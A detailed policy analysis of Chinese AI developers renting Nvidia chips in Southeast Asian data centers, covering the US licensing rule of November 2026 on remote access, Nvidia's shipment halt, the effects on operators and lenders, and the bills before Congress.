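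Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and its competitor MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals if they could not rent abroad. Even DeepSeek, which uses Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. A national total doesn't show these differences between companies, since Alibaba could have enough compute for its next model while a smaller company has to postpone its own.

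### What renting cannot supply

Some work has to stay in China, however many chips are available in Johor, because of the ban on taking private data abroad. The ban prevents companies from customising a model in Malaysia on a Chinese hospital's patient records, for example, but not from training a general model there on public text.

ChinaTalk saw distance as a bigger obstacle, arguing that network delays probably prevented Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. This is doubtful, because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one site, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly already training in the region. A reader commenting on the article raised much the same objection and suggested that rules on exporting user data were the more serious barrier.

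Distance matters more for running models than for training them. A data round trip between Shanghai and Singapore takes at least 38 milliseconds, which somebody waiting for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. Delays are more of a problem for a system that chooses the next video while a user scrolls, or a program that calls a model hundreds of times to finish one task. Chinese firms often compromise by training models abroad and running them at home, where less powerful chips will do. Data center staff told Caijing that many firms had adopted this arrangement.

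Government work is another poor fit. A Chinese security agency would be unwise to put secret data on a foreign company's server, and American guidance in 2025 warned providers against knowingly supporting military intelligence. Corvino assigns 45,000 of the 237,000 H100-equivalents he estimates are in use to surveillance, military-related and industrial work, though this is the figure he is least confident in. Despite these obstacles, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

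Renting also gives a company little security. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. These contracts protect tenants from being outbid, but not from changes in US government rules. Tenants also cannot always get the newest hardware when they want it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* predicts that Chinese renters of Rubin chips will get small allocations, sometimes wait in queues, and face limits on how far they can adapt the machines to their own software. The article adds that a developer able to rent enough chips might train its models without much trouble.

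Moving to another region would take time. Someone in the AI chip industry told 王 that a company would have to find land, build on it, pass an environmental review and get Nvidia's approval, and that Washington might extend its rule there anyway. He expected Chinese companies to build more data centers at home with domestic chips instead, even if this was slower and less profitable.

### Good models, a few months behind

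If "need" means enough compute to develop and release competitive models, the evidence up to mid-November 2026 mostly supports Huang. Caijing reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came close to the best American models on several tests and beat some of them. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained it on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. If he was right, the start-up was able to rent enough computing power to develop a competitive model.

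IFP estimated that the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind American ones, and Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months. This is surprisingly small for companies with a seventh or a sixteenth of the compute. Part of the explanation may be distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which IFP considers a key reason Chinese developers keep up. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's best model, but China rejects such accusations. To the extent that they are true, Chinese developers need less compute partly because American companies have already used a great deal of it.

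If "need" means enough to match the American laboratories, Huang's claim is wrong. Those laboratories can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers at once, and no estimate suggests that renting brought Chinese companies close to them. Judging by their purchases of workstation chips, Chinese companies also lacked the compute to meet demand in their own market. Even their good models depended on continued access to chips abroad. After the November rule, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

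## The US licensing rule of November 2026 and its first effects

BIS's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, brought Chinese developers' access to rented chips abroad under US licensing. The rule has two main parts. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. They also need one to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. Neither part is an outright ban, because BIS can grant these licences, but companies that used to need no permission now have to wait for a decision.

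BIS issued the licensing rule as an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but the agency can revise it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order replaced the older term. For "SI semiconductors", the term in earlier rules was advanced AI chips.

### Shipments to the five countries

The published rule names five countries, though an earlier press report had listed seven. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

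This part of the rule is aimed at smuggling, so it applies regardless of who the buyer's customers are. If a Malaysian bank orders a rack of Blackwell servers to detect fraud, its supplier needs a licence, even though no Chinese company will use the servers. Until November, the supplier needed one only if the buyer in Malaysia had a Chinese parent. BIS restated that older requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

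The exemption covers companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Microsoft can therefore still have chips delivered to Johor without a licence, as long as the seller reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster says the exemption applies to American "ultimate consignees or end users". A Malaysian cloud provider that orders chips for an American tenant might try to qualify through the tenant, though BIS's summary refers only to chips "destined to" American companies.

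The rule covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so a seller cannot avoid it by shipping straight from a factory in Taiwan. Some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, which ends around 19 December.

### Supplying compute to Chinese companies

The second part of the rule applies to data centers "wherever located", so it also covers rentals in Norway or the Philippines. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will give a company with a Chinese parent access to a significant amount of compute. Access can be direct or indirect, so placing another company between the provider and the Chinese customer does not remove the requirement. The same restriction applies to customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

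BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million. This is the measure of computing speed that the Diffusion Rule used. A Blackwell chip scores about 40,000, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 per chip = 300 Blackwell chips (or about 750 H100s)

Four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would fall just below the 300-chip threshold, and adding a fifth rack would exceed it. At the price Indosat paid for INF Tech's servers, 300 chips would cost about $13 million. INF rents nearly eight times that many chips, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is about 120 times the threshold.

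A customer can still do useful work below the threshold. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with its own chips, 300 Blackwell chips could repeat V3's training run in about five months. That is fast enough for a university group or a company adapting an existing model, but far too slow for a developer that wants to compete with the best models of 2026.

Sites count together if they are "linked", meaning their operator has networked them to share resources and balance work as one system. A provider therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two linked buildings. It is less clear whether several small Chinese customers of one data center count together, because BIS refers to supplying "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another. A cautious provider would add them together.

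The licence requirement also applies when a data center changes customers. If a provider buys chips for a Japanese client and later rents them to a Chinese one, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips don't move. Whoever makes the transfer has to apply, which can be the data center's owner or its operator. BIS also expects chip sellers and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

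BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not completely overturn it. A provider can still rent a few dozen chips to a Chinese company without a licence, but above the threshold it can no longer rely on the argument that a service is not an export.

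The rule also applies more widely than BIS's 2025 guidance, which covered only training and depended on what the supplier knew about the model's purpose. The new test depends on the customer's parent company and how much compute the customer gets. A Chinese company may now need a licence to train a shopping assistant, or just to run finished models for its users. Critics had worried that Beijing might later order civilian start-ups to help the military. The rule partly addresses that concern, because BIS no longer has to show that the supplier knew of a military purpose.

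### The deadline for existing suppliers

Data centers that were already providing a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, so a provider that applies in February will probably be too late. Some early coverage, such as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), mistook the 90 days for the time before the rule took effect.

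A provider that misses the deadline and keeps serving its Chinese customers will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because it has no new shipment to control. The chips are already in the data center and the customer is the same, so it would be hard to call continued service a transfer. Most providers will still take the threat seriously, because they would soon have little to rent out if they couldn't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

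BIS will decide applications for the remote-access licence case by case. This is more favourable than the presumption of denial that applied to shipments to China under the 2023 rule. It also makes the outcome hard to predict, because BIS could approve most existing rentals or very few without changing the rule.

### Recommendation systems

The remote-access requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS says it exempted these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations, and to the data centers that serve them.

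It is also hard to police. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the provider may be able to see only how much power they use. Power use that follows users' waking hours would fit a recommendation system, while weeks of constant full power would look more like training. That could justify questioning the customer, but it would not prove what the chips were doing. Many providers will have to rely on the customer's word and a clause in the contract.

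### Chips designed outside the United States

BIS also tightened the conditions under which factories may make advanced chips for foreign designers. BIS presumes that any advanced chip a designer orders is a controlled data center chip unless the factory or the company that packages the chip can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show that a chip is not controlled, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

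Without the change, a Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips might set up a design firm in Singapore and have a Taiwanese factory make a substitute. BIS says it aims to oversee companies that try to use advanced production capacity in other countries. The change doesn't affect chips that Huawei designs and has made in China, which remain the main alternative.

### Three invented cases

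Suppose a Singaporean-owned cloud provider rents 1,000 Blackwell chips to a Chinese laboratory, which has used them to train language models since 2025. The provider has ordered 500 more for the same customer. The 1,000 chips are more than three times the threshold, so the provider needs a licence by 17 February to keep renting them out. The new chips need a licence both because they are going to Singapore and because the seller knows who will use them.

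If BIS refuses, the provider can reduce the laboratory's share to fewer than 300 chips or find another customer. A Japanese customer would remove the remote-access problem, but the supplier would still need a licence to ship the 500 new chips because they are going to Singapore and the provider has no American parent.

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in Johor. It can have 10,000 chips delivered there without a licence and use them itself or rent them to a German carmaker. It needs a licence, like anyone else, to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese internet company, because the American exemption covers only shipments to the five countries. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia to Tencent. If that lease was already running when BIS published the rule, the 90-day deadline applies; otherwise, Oracle would need a licence before the lease started.

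In the third case, a Malaysian-owned provider runs 2,000 chips that only rank videos for a Chinese-owned app. The recommendation exemption covers this work, so the provider can continue without a remote-access licence. If the app's owner starts using the same chips at night to train a chatbot, the exemption no longer applies and the provider needs a licence for the new use.

Even a provider that only ranks videos would have trouble expanding. The exemption does not cover the five-country requirement, so its supplier needs a licence to send more chips to Malaysia. The app's Chinese parent can't easily buy the chips itself, because the 2023 headquarters test still applies to it.

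### The official reasons, and when the work began

In its press release, BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It said cloud computing had made this kind of remote access increasingly possible. In the rule itself, BIS warned that a foreign power could use large amounts of compute to develop more effective weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to carry out cyberattacks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation.

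These are military and intelligence concerns, but the rule applies to nearly all large Chinese customers. That scope is consistent with the concerns if BIS believes that any Chinese company's advanced model could end up serving the state. The exemption for recommendation systems fits this reasoning because it excludes from the rule a large commercial use that BIS considers harmless. The rule's stated aim, to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, is broader, and achieving it would also slow their commercial progress.

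Washington was working on the subject before Huang resigned, although the rule appeared four days afterward and the timing suggested a connection with the scandal at Nvidia. At the end of August, the press reported that officials were considering whether to extend the chip restrictions to remote use. Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited". The rule also amends ten separate parts of the federal regulations, which probably took more than four days to draft.

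Officials had probably been planning for months to restrict remote access, but the scandal in early November may still have persuaded them to act sooner or go further. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS acted amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The firm adds that companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others.

The press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. BIS would normally write its own export rules. The wording suggests that the main push came from outside the Commerce Department, though the release doesn't explain why. The release is dated Sunday, 15 November, but both law firms say the rule was released on the 16th.

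### Nvidia stops shipments

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) carried the news on 26 November. Dell and Supermicro told customers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

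The report relied on three people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia and its partners were working out how to comply, and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. On 28 November, an industry insider told the Chinese business news service Yicai that the halt was temporary. The insider may have had separate information or only been interpreting the earlier report.

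Much of the halt follows from the rule. After 19 November, nobody could lawfully send new advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned or British-owned company in Malaysia without a licence, unless the grace period covered the shipment. Nvidia's own caution would matter mainly for American buyers, who remain exempt. If the halt includes their orders, it goes further than the law requires, perhaps because Nvidia and the server makers need time to check who owns each buyer and set up the reporting.

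The rule covers Brazil, but Brazil was not among the four countries in the report. The most likely explanation is that it buys fewer of these servers. Nvidia also had more reason to be careful in the four Southeast Asian countries, because Chinese companies were renting chips there and its checks on Megaspeed there had failed badly.

The halt affects plans for 2027 more than computing power that Chinese companies already rent. Aolani, for example, planned to install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines early that year. The Malaysian deliveries now need licences because Aolani has no American parent, as far as its published ownership shows. Nscale, which reportedly plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia to Tencent, also needs licences because it is British, as well as remote-access approval.

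### Operators and lenders

Cloud providers had little time and little guidance. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times' reporting, cites an executive's complaint that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. A provider with many Chinese customers had to decide within weeks whether to prepare an application, look for other tenants, or both.

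The same summary reports that banks had halted some lending. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, published on 1 December, describes an unnamed company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. The company had recently asked to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed the process, saying they needed to carry out due diligence.

The lenders have reason to be cautious, because data center loans last for years and borrowers repay them from tenants' rent. If the largest tenant is Chinese and the provider can't get a licence, the rent may stop in February while the debt remains. But refusing to extend a loan could bankrupt a borrower that might have found new customers, so a delay lets the bank see BIS's first decisions before making its own. Companies such as DayOne, which lease out buildings and don't own the chips, are less directly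 exposed, but they also need tenants who can fill the space.

Yicai's industry source expected data center construction in Southeast Asia to slow because the region could not use all the computing power itself if Chinese customers left. In May, China's state-backed telecommunications research academy had estimated that the region's computing center services would be worth more than $10 billion in 2026. That market had grown partly by serving Chinese customers, whose access was now uncertain.

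Besides Chinese and local customers, providers could rent to American developers, who have more money than Chinese developers and also want more compute. A provider in Johor that already has Blackwell chips would not need a remote-access licence to rent them to an American company. Chen Jingwei, a data center specialist, told Yicai that he expected operators in the region to look beyond Chinese companies for customers. Western companies are an obvious first choice, particularly if a provider can use an American tenant to qualify for the shipment exemption.

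Replacing a tenant is still difficult. The new customer may want a different type of chip or a connection to its other sites, and it can bargain hard if it knows the provider must fill the space by February. Providers with half-built sites are in a weaker position because they have no chips to offer there and can't easily order any. Reporting up to early December gave reason to expect that operators would find Western customers, but no named provider had announced replacing a large Chinese one.

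Chen also suggested that operators could use Chinese AI chips, though he thought these needed more time to mature. The US licensing system would then matter less to the data centers. But Chinese companies rented in Malaysia mainly to get access to Nvidia's best chips, and they can use Huawei's at home. Data centers with Chinese chips might appeal more to local customers, or to Chinese firms that need capacity near their users in the region.

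### The governments of the region

Singapore was reviewing the rule by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). This cautious response did not commit it to either helping or opposing the Americans. Public reactions from the Malaysian, Thai and Indonesian governments are harder to find.

All four have reason to be careful because they want investment from both American and Chinese companies. Wen wrote on 18 November that the curbs would test the region's data center ambitions. A government that openly criticised the rule could put at risk the licences its own companies now need, while one that promised to enforce it could discourage Chinese investors, who have spent heavily on data centers and much else in the region.

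BIS has also made it harder for Southeast Asian governments to stay out of the dispute. It warns in the rule that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which may face consequences including new licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system and restrictions on their exports to the United States. The export restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to AI. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, and it would have to decide how far to maintain that policy if Washington regarded it as tolerance of evasion.

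Malaysia has the most to lose from slower construction because companies have contracted for so much data center capacity in Johor. Thailand is under pressure for a different reason, which is that the White House's science adviser alleged in July that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on chips there. Reporters have named fewer large rentals in Indonesia, but INF Tech's chips are in Jakarta, and Tencent was reportedly planning to rent more in the country.

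Wen reported that US lawmakers were trying to add export control measures to the annual defence bill, so the region's governments could not rule out that Washington would tighten the rules again.

### Ways round the rule

The most obvious response is to move to another country, and companies in the industry have already discussed this. A seller can still ship chips without a licence to countries other than the five and those covered by older licence requirements, if it has no reason to think the chips will serve large Chinese customers. This could make the Philippines more attractive for the rest of Aolani's 22,000 chips. But a provider that follows the rules gains little by moving if its customers are Chinese, because the remote-access requirement applies worldwide.

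The move benefits a dishonest provider more clearly. BIS now examines shipments to Malaysia before they leave, whatever the buyer says about its customers. It may never hear of a shipment to a country not on the list if the seller believes a false account of who will use the chips. The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries is meant to address this, but officials would first have to notice the new pattern. They might still act before a large data center opens, because building one takes a long time.

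Chinese companies could also keep each rental below the threshold by using several unconnected providers. This would work better for running models than for training them, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which is difficult between separate sites with different owners. Hundreds of small rentals could serve many users, but they would be a poor substitute for the 36,000-chip cluster that ByteDance was planning.

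Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness. A company may look independent while a Chinese group controls it, or a customer without a Chinese parent may pass its computing power on to a company that has one. The rule covers indirect access and requires ownership checks, so both arrangements would need a licence above the threshold. Enforcement depends on what sellers and providers can find out and how hard they look when a large contract is at stake. The years of dispute over who owned and controlled Megaspeed show how difficult ownership can be to establish, even for one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region.

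## The dispute over cutting off rented access

Nobody seems to have responded directly to Jensen Huang's October remark. The senators, officials and analysts who discussed overseas data centers in the following weeks were reacting to the scandal over Alice Huang, reports of smuggling, or BIS's new rule. Garekar's *Data centres in S-E Asia could be the first to feel heat* (2026) reports that by 11 November US technology analysts were predicting tighter limits on renting to companies in China, but they were discussing the scandal rather than anything Jensen Huang had said about renting.

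The closest thing to a reply came at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December. In Hendrix's transcript, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely "in places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand", and concludes that "This cannot be tolerated." Huang had said much the same about remote use in October, but he usually concludes that restrictions don't work.

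### The chips stay abroad, and the provider can close the account

Nvidia defends these rentals partly by pointing to the chips' location. It said of ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia that the export rules were meant to allow cloud services outside restricted countries. A chip in Johor is subject to Malaysian law and to American pressure on its owner, and the provider can close the customer's account within minutes. Washington has no such control over the H200s it has allowed Nvidia to sell in China. By this reasoning, renting out chips is safer than the sales the US government already licenses, at least for chips of the same generation.

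The argument's weakness is that cutting off access only affects future models. A training run produces a file that the customer can copy home as soon as the run finishes, so a customer whose account is closed loses the chips but keeps every model it has trained on them. Cutting off access also works less well once customers expect it, and China's largest technology companies were already moving some of their 2027 budgets to domestic chips.

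A similar problem with military use came up at the hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk that the Chinese military would get access to its chips. Huang defended the company's position that the military was unlikely to depend on American technology, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). That is plausible for anything that has to work during a war, because the military would not want a foreign owner to be able to cut off its access. It is much less convincing for training, because the military would no longer need the chips once the model was trained.

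### American suppliers earn the money

Nvidia also argues that winning foreign clouds' business brings tens of billions of dollars to the United States. The estimates of rented capacity allow a rough check. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 400,000 Blackwell chips. At the $43,000 a chip that Indosat paid, the hardware would cost:

400,000 chips × $43,000 = about $17 billion

Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. All the chips that Chinese companies were renting therefore cost about as much as two weeks of that revenue.

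Nvidia's future loss could be larger. The Institute for Progress had expected rented capacity to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027 under the old rules. At the same price, the extra hardware would cost about $31 billion, or about 7% of a year's data center revenue at the November rate. That figure probably overstates Nvidia's loss, because the price includes the server maker's share and other customers might buy the chips.

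At the hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Huang why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed when American companies wanted the same chips. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a newsletter's abridged transcript, includes the exchange. Huang's answer explains why Nvidia has foreign customers, but not whether American customers had to wait while Megaspeed got its chips.

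If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, restricting rentals changes who gets the chips but costs the company little. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", The Next Web reported. By that principle, he has little reason to object during a shortage when a chip goes to Texas instead of to a Chinese tenant in Johor. If demand weakens, his argument about lost revenue becomes stronger.

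### Would a ban help Huawei?

Huang's main argument, made in prepared remarks to House lawmakers on 1 December, is that restricting American suppliers could in the longer term leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). 5G is the generation of mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

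He was defending licensed sales, but the argument may fit rentals better. Beijing already protects much of Huawei's home market. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s its US licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on them in the first half of its financial year. Shipments picked up the following quarter, when Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China. That was more than Bloomberg's account at the end of October had suggested, but only about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Renting abroad let Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's newest chips while both governments obstructed purchases. Once they lose that access, they have more reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips.

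Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, made a prediction similar to Tao and Chi's. He expected Nvidia to face tougher competition in China as more developers adapted their software to Chinese hardware, even if Washington later relaxed its rules. In September Huawei had opened development of CANN, the software for its Ascend AI chips, to outside programmers, which should make the switch easier. A state newspaper has an interest in telling Americans that their restrictions will backfire, but Huang says much the same.

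The reply is that Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. For the next year or two, a Chinese developer that loses 5,000 rented Blackwells will mostly end up with less compute. Xiang conceded that training the largest models still takes advanced hardware, although "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all". Inference means running a finished model, and Chinese chips will probably take over that work first.

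Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a policy statement on 27 July that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," a position EconoTimes contrasts with Huang's. Huawei would benefit less from a protected market if it couldn't get the machines it needs to make better chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in these restrictions, as Huang does in the opposite policy. Amodei's sentence is about sales rather than renting. Anthropic also called for stronger action against smuggling and other efforts to evade export controls, but renting was mostly lawful in July, and it is unclear whether "evade" was meant to cover it.

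Jensen Huang has held his view since at least May 2025, when he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, read out that statement at the hearing. Gallego was concerned that Alice Huang might have influenced the chief executive's lobbying. Jensen Huang testified that nobody had suggested to him at the time that she might have links to Chinese intelligence, according to Decoding Fox News. They didn't discuss whether his argument was right.

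### Renting what they can't buy

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued against rentals in June 2026 when he introduced a bill with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that adversaries, especially China, must not dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reported that BIS gave a similar reason for the November rule.

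Critics of rented access are right about the technology of training, since a rented chip does the same work as an owned one. Nvidia's supporters can answer that tenants have a less secure hold on the chips than owners do and can't pass them on to a weapons laboratory, but neither limit makes the models they train any worse.

Renting in Malaysia does little harm if the chip ban is meant to keep American hardware out of Chinese military facilities. But if Washington wants to limit the compute available for Chinese models, renting defeats much of the ban's purpose, because it supplies perhaps a quarter to a third of the compute Chinese companies use. Officials have cited both aims. The November rule states the broader one, undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and Gottheimer's argument is hard to rebut on that aim.

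The other argument for restriction is that providers don't know what their customers are doing. Huang told the senators he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send its chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. But when Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had also checked Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang said the company was learning about them "through media reports, just as you are". Nvidia had been inspecting Megaspeed's sites since at least 2025, and if it still didn't know which companies were related to its customer, it could hardly have known what that customer's tenants were training.

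Warren had raised a slightly different problem earlier in the year. In June, The Next Web reported her criticism of loopholes that let Chinese companies acquire advanced chips through subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such subsidiaries have needed a licence since 2023, so the problem she described is mostly one of enforcement. Tighter rules on renting would not fix it, just as better inspections would not stop lawful renting. Speakers at the hearing often treated the two problems as one. Scott, for instance, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls.

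### Renting with conditions

One option between a ban and free access is to let Chinese companies rent if they accept checks. Gottheimer and Moolenaar's bill, the Cloud Security Act, is a mild version of this. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This is a surprisingly small step for two lawmakers who call renting a major loophole, but providers would have little reason to lobby against it.

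Voluntary reporting would work best with providers that are already careful. Suppose a Malaysian company earns 70% of its revenue from one Chinese tenant and notices that the tenant's engineers share an address with a defence institute. The company could lose most of its revenue by reporting this, and staying silent would not violate the bill. A large American cloud company with thousands of customers would risk a much smaller share of its revenue by reporting one of them. Voluntary reporting also depends on the provider noticing something suspicious.

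On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where chips are. The expanded compliance programme was to cover more than 100,000 chips already deployed. Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000, so the first stage may not cover much more than one large customer's purchases. Location data also helps only against smuggling, because a chip in Johor stays there when a Chinese laboratory rents it.

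Inspections have had some effect. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. When Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked why, Huang said Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". But Megaspeed received thousands more Nvidia chips that November, and inspections are of little use if Nvidia cannot stop such deliveries.

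BIS's November rule can also allow conditional access, because the agency will judge applications case by case. It could approve a 2,000-chip rental on condition that the tenant names its owners, keeps records of its training runs and accepts inspections, or it could refuse nearly everyone. Records would be more useful than a customer's promises because they could be checked against the power the machines used, though a determined tenant could still describe a military project as a commercial one.

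Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and senators may get a chance to ask him which it will be. The committee authorised a subpoena on 3 December after he reportedly indicated that he might not come. CBS News reports that he promised that same day to attend.

He may also face questions about who wrote the rule. BIS had said that the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This criticism is of the process, not the policy, but it could have practical consequences because BIS staff must decide applications under a text that others reportedly wrote.

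### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress was considering at least five bills that bear on renting, directly or indirectly.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on renting | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Bring remote use of controlled technology under export control law | Direct | Passed by the House, not yet by the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Direct, through language on overseas data centers | Key senators and House leaders agree to put it in the defence bill |
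| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Little, because it targets smuggling | As above |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan | Indirect, by making Chinese chips harder to improve | As above |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | More information, but no ban | Introduced in the House in June |

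The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act before Huang resigned, as International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) noted on 12 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the legislation they expected.

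The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy, is a faster route. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach measures that might not pass alone. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

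Scott approved the chip measures on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes this as the last approval the measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, more cautiously describes it as the first time he had signalled support. Congress was expected to release the combined text within days but had not held a final vote.

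The language on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania backs, targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Its exact terms will matter, because BIS's rule already covers much of this. A law would mainly add permanence, because BIS can revise or drop its own rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. A law would also weaken any provider's claim, based on BIS's 2009 opinion, that renting is not an export.

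Restricting rented access overseas might still leave some routes open. Nanos and colleagues point out that it is not illegal for Chinese companies to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. It is unclear how that fits with a BIS rule covering data centers "wherever located", and language written only for overseas sites would not resolve the question.

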